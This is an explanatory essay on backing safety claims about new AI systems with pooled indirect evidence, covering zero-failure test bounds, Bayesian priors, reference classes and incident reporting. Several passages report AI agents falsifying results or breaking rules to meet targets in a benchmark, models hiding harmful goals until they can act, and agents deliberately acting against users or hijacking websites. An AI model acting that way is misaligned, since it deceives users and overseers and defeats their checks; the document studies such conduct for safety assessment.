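# Supporting safety claims about new AI systems from pooled indirect evidence and reference classes

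## Why claims about a new system need evidence from elsewhere

A safety claim is a statement about how much harm a system will cause in a stated use, such as that a medical device will injure fewer than one patient in 10,000. In nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries, engineers defend such claims with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and some government bodies have adopted safety cases, but a new AI system has hardly any record of its own. Much of the evidence its developer can offer therefore comes from elsewhere, such as earlier models, rival products, incident reports or tests run on many systems.

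### The safety case and its evidence

Safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, since the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the safety case to this reaction and names its four parts: scope (the conditions under which the argument holds), objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments and evidence. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

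Their sketch of a case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, requires the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one in ten million per year. Nobody could check that figure by running the system and counting such events.

Critics argue that an adequate safety case is so hard to write and review that attempting one can create false assurance. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners consider the method effective. There is even less basis for confidence in safety cases for frontier AI. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for such a system. Their open questions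 include how to specify the top-level claim and how far evaluation results generalise.

N is a hypothetical coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its customers' machines. It replaces an earlier agent, P, which completed 10 million tasks with no detected severe events, defined here as the destruction or leak of customer data. The developer wants to claim that N causes fewer than one severe event per 100,000 tasks. So far, it has run N on 3,000 test tasks and detected no severe events.

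Direct evidence comes from the new system itself, in tests or in use. For N, it includes those 3,000 tasks, the results of hired attackers trying to trick N into leaking files, and the logs from N's first weeks with customers. Indirect evidence is about something else but bears on the new system. It includes P's 10 million tasks, incident reports about other companies' agents, and the developer's history of catching faults before release. Whether evidence is direct or indirect depends on the claim, so P's record would be direct evidence for a claim about P.

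Direct evidence has an obvious advantage, in that nobody has to argue that N resembles N. Its weakness is quantity.

### How much a clean test can establish

Suppose that every task carries the same small chance p of a severe event, and that one task's outcome does not affect another's. The chance that a single task is clean is then 1 − p, and the chance that n tasks in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence (the 95% upper bound), look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

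(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean tasks, the bound on N's rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The claim needs a bound a hundred times lower, one in 100,000, which would require about 300,000 clean tasks. The gap is easier to understand by comparing how often agents of different quality would complete each test without a severe event.

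| N's true rate of severe events | Chance that 3,000 tasks are all clean | Chance that 300,000 tasks are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 74% |

An agent ten times more dangerous than the claim allows would pass the short test about three times in four. The long test would catch it, but even an agent ten times safer than it needs to be has roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one severe event during that test. The claim can still be supported after a single event, but the same method then requires about 474,000 tasks in total before the bound falls to one in 100,000.

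All of this assumes that the test tasks resemble what customers will ask of N and that someone notices every severe event. If either assumption fails, the true bound is worse than 3/n.

### An old problem in safety engineering

Engineers encountered this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and by the early 1990s software was taking over functions to which such limits applied. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life. They asked whether anyone could know that a given program met the requirement.

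Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for t hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running for at least another t hours before it fails. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early and the rest take longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

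Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for the first failure when testing one unit is about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units side by side reduces the wait to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

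The calculation became more widely known when it was applied to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) put that rate into the zero-failure formula. They found that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before launch.

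A decade later, one company, Waymo, has come close to that distance, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But it drove those miles while running a service, after the decision to launch that they might have informed. Waymo treats the record as retrospective validation and judges readiness by a safety case. The record also doesn't meet RAND's condition, because the miles included a fatal crash, whoever was at fault. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 Arizona news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company still has too few fatal crashes to report them as a separate category.

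N's target is far less strict than aviation's, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a coding agent at once, so sometimes the developer should simply run the 300,000 tasks. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that when simulated tests are easy to run in large numbers, confidence depends on whether the test set-up is faithful and whether the mechanism that judges each result can be trusted. N's 300,000 tasks would take place in mock companies with mock customer data, and the program marking them may miss a subtle leak. The results would then support a claim only about N in the mock companies.

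The same article explains that how strong a claim the evidence can support depends on the system, what people can find out about it, and what they already know about similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although later writers often attributed one to their 1993 paper.

### What prior belief contributes

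That last factor is where indirect evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives its contribution a definite size. The rule is simplest in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that a system is safe mean a probability of 75%. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the system is safe than if it is not. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

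Suppose, for simplicity, that N is either safe, with one severe event per million tasks, or unsafe, with one per 10,000. From the table, the probability of 3,000 clean tasks is 99.7% if N is safe and 74% if it is unsafe, so the likelihood ratio is 0.997/0.74, or about 1.35. An assessor who began at even odds that N is safe ends at 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57%. One who began at 9 to 1, because of what earlier agents had done, ends at about 12 to 1, or 92%.

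The two assessors saw the same test, so almost all of the difference between them, and most of the second one's confidence, existed before the test began. Strigini (2025) makes this point about RAND's figures in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. He thinks RAND's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is miles without accidents, but that nobody builds a car that way, because developers take many precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile. Confidence after safe operation depends heavily on that earlier confidence. He grants that such calculations assume an unchanging system in unchanging use, which is normally false, but he still finds them useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will not do better under real ones.

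An assessor can also assign a likelihood ratio to evidence that can't be counted in tasks or miles, such as an outside review of N's code or a rival's incident report. Multiplying several ratios together is valid only if the sources do not share a flaw. Justifying the numbers is the hard part, and an assessor who starts at odds of 9 to 1 should explain why.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that experience with similar products is weak evidence about a new one, because inferences from it are open to two separate errors. The sample of old products may misrepresent the population it came from, and the new product may not belong to that population at all. They knew of no convincing measure of software similarity that could settle the second doubt. Even on generous assumptions, a perfect record supports only modest confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and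 the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, leaving a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. A developer that has built ten safe agents therefore has a respectable starting point for N, but is still far from certain.

### Two common arguments from other systems

When developers rely on evidence from other systems, they usually reason in more familiar terms than odds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and classifies the kinds of reasoning they use. It gives two examples of this more familiar reasoning and classifies both as induction, that is, generalising from observed cases.

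One argument, the argument from an updated version, is that a new language model is safe because customers have used earlier versions safely for over a year and the new model does at least as well on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. N's developer would argue the same way from P, whose record covers far more tasks than N's tests. If P's 10 million tasks were N's own, and if someone would have noticed every severe event, the upper bound on the rate of severe events would be three in 10 million, more than 30 times lower than the claim requires.

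Each condition needs its own argument. "Used safely" means that nobody noticed a severe event, and an unnoticed leak leaves the same record as no leak. The record also covers P's tasks, not N's. N may take on longer jobs or work with tools that P never had, and customers who trusted P may give N more access than they gave P. Lee and colleagues warn that confidence in an inductive argument depends on how well the tests represent real conditions, and that analogies between systems weaken as architecture or context diverge. The benchmark is meant to show that P's good record applies to N, but a few thousand items are too few to show this. It could reveal that N was dramatically worse than P, but it would usually miss a rise from one severe event per million tasks to one per 10,000.

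The other example is the argument from comparison with widely used models. A new model with no particular ancestry scores as well on safety benchmarks as well-known systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and its developer concludes that it is acceptable. This argument shares the weaknesses of the argument from an updated version and lacks its main strength. Only the scores connect the new model to the field record of the well-known ones, and two models can earn equal scores while failing in different ways outside the test. Wide use is also little evidence of how often the well-known models fail. In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, "no worse than" claims often relied on a baseline whose own safety was unspecified. Lee and colleagues also note that existing systems, including human procedures, often never went through rigorous validation.

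The paper's own case study shows how little a comparison can establish. In a pilot for assessing government tenders, a language model replaced one of two human reviewers. Over 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of their reviews on average, and pairs of one human and the model in 2.8%. Lee and colleagues read this as satisfying the "no worse than" criterion. But if the percentages count tenders, the 0.2-point gap is less than half a tender, which is too small to rank the two arrangements. Agreement between two reviewers also doesn't establish that either is right. The study used consistency as its measure because tenders have no definitive correct score, so the human baseline had never been checked for correctness either.

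## Wording the claim and choosing the reference class

A developer who calls N safe might mean that N rarely destroys customer data, that N has no hidden aim of doing so, or that N is no more dangerous than P. These claims need different evidence, and a record that strongly supports one can give almost no support to another.

### Claims about a rate

A rate claim compares the number of events with the exposure, the amount of use in which they could have occurred. For example, "N causes fewer than one severe event per 100,000 tasks" measures exposure in tasks. Under this claim, a customer who gives 2,000 tasks a year to N has up to a 2% chance each year of losing or leaking data. The claim allows almost 100 severe events over 10 million tasks.

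The choice of unit affects how N compares with P. Suppose P did a job as one task and N splits it into ten short ones. N's rate per task could then be a tenth of P's while customers lose as much data as before. Counting jobs, hours or customers would avoid this, as long as the developer counts P's record the same way.

Tasks also count as separate evidence only if each could have failed independently of the others. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 simulated workplaces where breaking a rule would help an agent reach a target. In one, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database holds only 30, plus 25 whose lab results are just over the limit and whose files the agent can edit. Each scenario comes in two wordings, so a model does 80 runs. Claude Opus 4.7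 broke no rules in all 80. If the runs were independent, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for the rate of violations would be 4.5%. Li and colleagues counted the 40 scenarios instead, because both runs of a pair share the same files and the same opportunity to break a rule, and this gave an upper end of 8.81%.

The same correction could shrink P's record. If the danger depends mostly on how each customer has arranged backups and permissions, and P worked for 500 customers, then the record contains closer to 500 trials than 10 million.

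### Claims that compare

The claim "N is no riskier than P" requires the same measurement of both systems under the same conditions, although it sounds more modest. Lee and colleagues recommend this form, "at least as safe as the previous version", for cases where nobody can quantify absolute safety. For severe events, the comparison takes a lot of testing, since N would need its own 10 million clean tasks to get as low a bound as P's. Developers therefore tend to compare milder and more frequent failures, and must argue separately that the rates of these failures rise and fall with those of the severe ones.

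Li and colleagues ran such a comparison on nine product families, giving each current model and its 2025 predecessor the same 40 scenarios. The share of runs with a deliberate violation rose in four families and fell in five. Most of the changes were small enough to be chance. The two clear changes were both increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues consider their benchmark suitable for comparing versions but not for estimating how often incidents happen in real use, so even a perfect score would not support N's rate claim.

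A comparison also needs a margin, because no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal. These margins accumulate over successive releases. Even if it is true that each of ten releases is at most 20% riskier than the one before, the tenth may be about six times as risky as the original system.

### Claims about a standing property

Some claims are about a property of the model rather than how often something happens, such as the claim that N has no hidden harmful goal, meaning one that its developers did not intend and that it conceals until it has a chance to act. P's 10 million tasks all came from a single model, which either has such a goal or lacks it, so they amount to one observation about what the developer's training produces. That observation is imperfect, because a model waiting for a chance to act would also have a clean record.

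For a standing property, then, the sample is the number of models. Suppose the developer has released ten earlier models, all known to be free of hidden goals, and that each new model has the same independent chance q of having one. The 95% upper bound comes from the equation used for clean tasks:

(1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a developer's checks find no hidden goals in ten earlier models, the chance that the next model has one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, because it is accurate only for small rates. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 models with no hidden goals found. If the checks catch only half of all hidden goals, the bound for ten models doubles to 52%.

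The 26% is the worst value of q that the record doesn't rule out. The rule of succession, which gave a 1-in-12 chance of failure after ten successes out of ten, instead averages over all values of q, starting from the assumption that each was equally likely.

Under that starting assumption, Zabell (1989) shows in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the rule, that after m clean cases, the probability that a longer series of n cases, including those m, is all clean is (m + 1)/(n + 1). If a developer has made ten clean models and plans ten more, the probability that all of the new ones will be clean is 11/21, or 52%. This probability approaches zero as the planned series grows, so no record could make it likely that a training method never produces a bad model.

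An assessor can get a lower estimate of the risk by giving some initial weight to the possibility that the method never fails. If the assessor starts at even odds between "this method never fails" and "every value of q is equally likely", ten clean models raise the probability that the method never fails to 11/12 and lower the chance of a bad eleventh model to 1 in 144. The twelvefold improvement comes entirely from the starting belief. With so few models, a claim about hidden goals has to rest mainly on examining N itself.

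### Exchangeability

All these calculations treat N as one more case of the same kind. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that the probability of a series of outcomes doesn't depend on their order. If N follows ten predecessors, an assessor who doesn't yet know any of the outcomes must consider it exactly as probable that only the third model is bad as that only N is bad. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) describe statistical inference in general as passing from a sample to a new individual, and exchangeability as one way to justify that step.

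The assumption fails if capability rises from one model to the next. Keeping a goal hidden takes skill, and if later models have more of it, the eleventh is the most likely of the eleven to be bad. Suppose the chance of a bad model doubles with each release and reaches 100% at the eleventh. The tenth then had a 50% chance of being bad, the ninth 25%, and so on back to the first. Multiplying the chances that each of these ten was clean gives a 29% chance that the developer would see ten clean models, even though the eleventh was certain to be bad.

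Whether a trend exists depends on the property. Li and colleagues found no common direction in their nine families, so treating old and new models as exchangeable may be tolerable for the violations they measured. Attitudes to risk do seem to have shifted. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that leading 2026 models are more consistent than older ones and closer to risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble by its average payoff. The paper attributes the change to newer models more often choosing the option with the best expected value. That could make N easier to predict from one situation to the next but make P a worse guide to it. For example, a risk-averse agent might refuse to run an untested script on a live database, while a risk-neutral one would run it if the average result looked good.

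Even a perfectly exchangeable record covers only the kinds of event that someone thought to count. Zabell points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1991) that the classical theories of induction start from a fixed list of possible outcomes and have trouble with previously unsuspected ones. N may be able to cause a kind of harm that nobody was looking for in P's logs.

### The reference class problem

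N may be exchangeable with some earlier systems even if it is not exchangeable with all of them. The reference class is the set of systems whose record is used as a guide to the new one. John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Any individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with its own statistics. A fifty-year-old man with a lung disease who has moved to a warm climate has one life expectancy as a fifty-year-old, another as a patient and a third as an emigrant.

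Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when the classes nest inside one another, but often they only overlap. A new system might belong both to "models from this developer" and to "agents that can delete production databases". Neither class contains the other, and if too few earlier systems belonged to both to provide reliable statistics, the rule doesn't determine which class to use. It also doesn't set a minimum number of cases for statistics to count as reliable.

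Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if we treat probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. An assessor can report being 95% sure that N is safe without choosing a reference class, but that gives nobody else a reason to share the figure. To justify it by what happened to similar systems, the assessor must choose which systems to count. Hájek concludes that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. There is one probability that N is safe given that it is a successor to P, and another given that it is a coding agent, but neither is an unconditional probability that N is safe.

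This is little trouble for insurers because they make many predictions, so they can try several ways of sorting their customers and keep the one that predicts claims best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way across many predictions, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A developer about to release N is mostly dealing with an individual case.

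At least five classes are plausible for N.

| Reference class | What it offers | Main weakness as a guide to N |
|---|---|---|
| The last version, P | 10 million tasks, similar customers | A single model, so almost no evidence about standing properties |
| The developer's model family | Perhaps ten models with related training | Older members were much less capable |
| All frontier models | Dozens of models, many kinds of failure | Different training, and mostly different work |
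| All coding agents | The same kind of work and the same kind of harm | Access rights and reporting vary from company to company |
| Human programmers | Decades of experience, and a standard customers already accept | People don't share one flaw across thousands of copies |

Reference classes that closely resemble a new system tend to contain less data, and the results of Li and colleagues allow a small test of whether resemblance or quantity matters more. Predicting each of the nine newer models' violation rates from its own predecessor misses by 8.4 percentage points on average, while using the mean of all nine older models, 31.5%, misses by 12.6. The predecessor gives the worse prediction in three of the nine families, including GPT, where its rate was only 6.3%. The midpoint of the two predictions misses by 7.6 points on average, slightly less than the predecessor alone. Nine families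 are too few to establish which method is best, but the result is a reason not to rely on the predecessor alone.

Similar tasks can also have very different violation rates. Two of Li and colleagues' scenarios involve nearly the same work, checking whether experimental data pass a statistical threshold and writing a report. Models falsified results or otherwise broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. If someone had put the two tasks in one class because they use the same tools, and used one task's rate to predict the other's, the estimate would have been wrong by a factor of about 15.

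### Reference class forecasting

Project planners have a routine for choosing a reference class. *Planning for the planning fallacy* credits the idea behind it to Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and their co-authors. The idea is that people underestimate how long a project will take because they think through its own steps (the inside view), when they should ask how long similar projects usually take (the outside view).

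Kahneman's example is a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, was then asked about similar teams and recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

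Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes reference class forecasting in three steps. The forecaster identifies a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. The forecaster then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class and decides where the new project falls in it. In practice, this means moving the planners' best guess towards the class average and widening their margin of error. The corrections can be large, since rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and road projects 20.4% more.

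Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers in *Reference class forecasting* and found generally positive results for the method. But in one of the studies they cover, it outperformed other methods only when the past projects were very similar to the new one. Another study, of 52 projects, found that matching on more properties improved accuracy but left fewer projects to match, which made the results less reliable. In a third, of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, with no overall economic gain.

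Critics such as Peter Love also dispute the theory behind it. They argue that overruns come largely from complexity and honest error, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. If they are right, a standard correction for optimism addresses the wrong cause, and a forecaster should find out why past projects overran before assuming that the next one will.

Severe events are harder to forecast from a reference class than railway costs. Every finished railway has a cost, so 50 railways give a distribution with a middle and a spread. Ten AI models without a severe event give ten zeros, and an assessor can calculate little from those beyond an upper bound on the rate of such events. Two of Flyvbjerg's own warnings also apply to N. The outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and a reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology.

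### The dispute over the "outside view"

AI forecasters adopted Kahneman's vocabulary enthusiastically, and some later regretted it. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) recalls someone arguing that the outside view is the only way to think about an AI taking off far beyond human ability, because nobody has ever seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought the opposite, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

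His main complaint was that the term "outside view" had come to cover much more than reference classes. He had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias, and doubting a conclusion because it sounds like science fiction. He thought all of these were useful, but the evidence in favour of the outside view came from reference class forecasting, and people were wrongly extending its reputation to the other methods. He roughly estimated that only 20% of uses still involved a reference class. He proposed permanently dropping the term and naming the method each time. He also accepted a reader's correction that many so-called reference classes are only analogies, with fewer cases and a looser resemblance.

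One reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to give those up. The reviewer found the distinction between outside and inside views useful and thought it was enough to ask speakers what they meant. Another commenter saw a real pattern in Kokotajlo's lists, which was that the outside methods rely on regularities in past events and the inside methods on causal reasoning. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own, partly because he doubted that people shared an understanding of the term.

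Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for a safety case, whatever wording suits conversation. "On the outside view, N is safe" could mean that ten earlier models were clean, that most experts aren't worried, or that disasters are rare. A reviewer can check the first statement by asking which ten models and how anyone knows they were clean. The other two need a different kind of support, which is easy to overlook when all three have the same name. The distinction between a class and an analogy matters for the same reason. *The outside view*, a text on corporate decisions, cites a 2012 study of private equity investments in which an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. An argument from P alone, one well-known predecessor, is closer to a familiar analogy than to a reference class, at least for standing properties.

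### Fixing the class in advance

No rule determines the right reference class, but an assessor can keep the results from influencing the choice. Suppose that one of the developer's ten earlier models turned out to have a hidden goal. With all ten counted, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next model has one is 39%. Then someone remembers that this model was an experimental release for a few customers and leaves it out. The remaining nine are clean, so the bound falls to 28%. The exclusion may be reasonable, but nobody would have thought of it if the experimental model had been clean too.

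The developer should write down the claim, its unit, the members of the reference class and the grounds for exclusion before anyone looks at the outcomes. The rules should cover awkward cases, such as models withdrawn early or released to only a few testers, and specify who decides whether a borderline incident counts as severe. Developers usually know their own history already, so an outsider who doesn't know it should draw up the rules for that part of the record.

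Assessors should also commit to reporting results for several reference classes, because an assessor who tries five and publishes one will be tempted to choose the most flattering. Statistical methods can weight the classes instead of choosing among them, but someone must still decide which ones to include. Where the results disagree, assessors should offer an explanation that yields a prediction of its own.

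Suppose P has no severe events in 10 million tasks, while rival coding agents have 30 in 2 million, or 1.5 per 100,000, which is too high a rate for N's claim. The developer suggests that the rates differ because the rivals' customers let their agents delete databases and P's customers did not. If so, the rivals' events should be concentrated in tasks with deletion rights. Suppose all 30 occurred in the 400,000 tasks with deletion rights and none in the other 1.6 million. The upper bound on the rate for tasks without deletion rights is then about one in 530,000, well within N's claim.

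The developer now has to narrow the claim to N without deletion rights. Lee and colleagues call this a constrained claim, one that holds only within stated operating conditions. Because the developer thought of the explanation after seeing the totals, it should also fit incidents from a later period before anyone relies on it.

A less favorable explanation is that the rivals' customers report a larger share of incidents. In that case P's clean record is misleading, and the rivals' 1.5 per 100,000 is the better starting point for N. If the developer can't tell which explanation is right, it should make only a claim that the rivals' figure would also support.

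## Collecting deployment records and incident data

P's clean record is evidence of safety only to the extent that a severe event would have been recorded. An assessor using the record needs to know what counted as an event, how much exposure there was, what share of events someone would have noticed, and which version of P was running with which safeguards. Most records lack at least one of these details.

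The definition of an event shifts when people count whatever is easiest to count. California long required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, occasions when the automation stopped driving or a test driver took over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the resulting rates depend on the routes and testing strategy a company chooses as well as on its cars, and that the state doesn't offer them as a comparison between companies. P's developer similarly has to decide, preferably in advance, whether P deleting a database counts as a severe event if the customer restores it from a backup within the hour.

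Exposure data goes missing because nobody needs it to deal with a single incident. An engineer fixing a fault wants the log of the failed task, not the number of tasks that succeeded.

When a developer changes a product but keeps its name, deployment records can omit which version and safeguards were in use. Suppose P required a person to approve every deletion during the first 8 million of its 10 million tasks, then dropped the requirement. If N won't require approval either, only the last 2 million tasks resemble N's use, and the 95% upper bound rises from 3 in 10 million to 1.5 in a million.

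### Correcting a clean record for missed events

The detection rate, d, is the share of severe events that someone would have noticed and recorded. If severe events happen at rate p per task, recorded ones happen at rate d × p. The highest rate compatible with n tasks and no recorded event then comes from almost the same equation as before:

(1 − dp)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/(d × n)

Watching n tasks at detection rate d counts as watching d × n tasks perfectly. At a 30% detection rate, P's 10 million clean tasks count as 3 million, and the bound rises from 3 in 10 million to 1 in a million, which is still ten times lower than N's claim requires. If detection fell below 3%, P's record would no longer support a rate of one in 100,000, even for P itself.

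The 30% detection rate needs its own evidence. The developer could stage severe events with dummy data, for instance by copying fake customer records out through P's tools, and count how many its monitors and customers report. If they report 6 of 20, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 14%. At 14%, P's record counts as 1.4 million tasks, and the upper bound on the rate of severe events is about two in a million. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the developer can claim only 90% confidence in the result.

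An average detection rate can also be misleading. Customers nearly always notice a destroyed database, but a quiet leak may leave no trace they would recognise. If monitoring detects 90% of destructions and 5% of leaks, the bound has to use the 5%, because all the missed events could be leaks. The bound is then 6 in a million, much closer to the limit. If nobody could have noticed a leak, even a long record for P is no evidence about leaks.

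### What the available sources count

For evidence about systems other than P, the developer depends on records that other people keep.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms involving AI that reached the media, submitted by contributors | None |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News stories about actual or plausible future harm, sorted by AI | None |
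| Company logs | Whatever the developer records, potentially every run | The company has it |
| US federal crash reports | Qualifying crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance | None, but Waymo publishes its miles |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | Not among the required items |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control | None public |

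The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked its entries on driverless cars against California's mandatory record. Companies that test such cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total miles once a year. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Allowing for late reporting raised it to 0.20 at most, which could still be due to chance. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California's record, classified the same way, had incidents in every month.

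Finding few coding agents in the database is therefore little reassurance to a developer. The entries are more useful for showing which kinds of harm are possible. Abraham and colleagues also think experts can learn more from the stories than a statistical model can. From their own reading, they picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. But those are mostly changes in exposure, and the researchers already knew the industry's history.

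The OECD's monitor uses looser criteria. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, classifies a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic as a "hazard" because it describes harms that might happen, citing recent cyber incidents at the company. Under this rule, candid warnings add to the count, so the total depends partly on which companies publish their concerns.

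Company logs could supply everything an assessor needs, if the company searches them and lets outsiders do the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An assessor can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing the total number of runs. Outsiders also can't count on hearing about every incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions that OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it.

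US crash reports are more systematic. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. It does not require them to report miles driven. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, first removed hundreds of duplicate records. They then removed about a quarter of the remaining crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes, 22% of which they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, a car scraping its underside while entering a car park counted as a crash, so a series that spans the change mixes two definitions.

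IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company shares its driverless mileage. IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to disclose this figure. Waymo supports fuller reporting, but federal legislation on driverless cars was stalled in July 2026, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

Researchers can still learn something without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, so it can include every company that reports crashes. But the mix doesn't show how often crashes happen. If collisions at intersections fall from 40% to 20% of all crashes while the total crash rate triples, the rate of intersection collisions has risen by 50%.

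### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced AI models to meet binding obligations under the AI Act. Its drafters expected those obligations to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which also defines when one model is similar enough to another, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

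The reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, so an incident nobody notices has no deadline. To help detect incidents, the Code has companies search media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell users where to report problems. A report must cover the harm, the model, the chain of events and any safeguards that failed. It should also include relevant patterns, such as data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The number of users or tasks isn't on the list, so an official at the EU's AI Office who receives ten reports about one model and two about another can't tell from the reports alone which model is safer.

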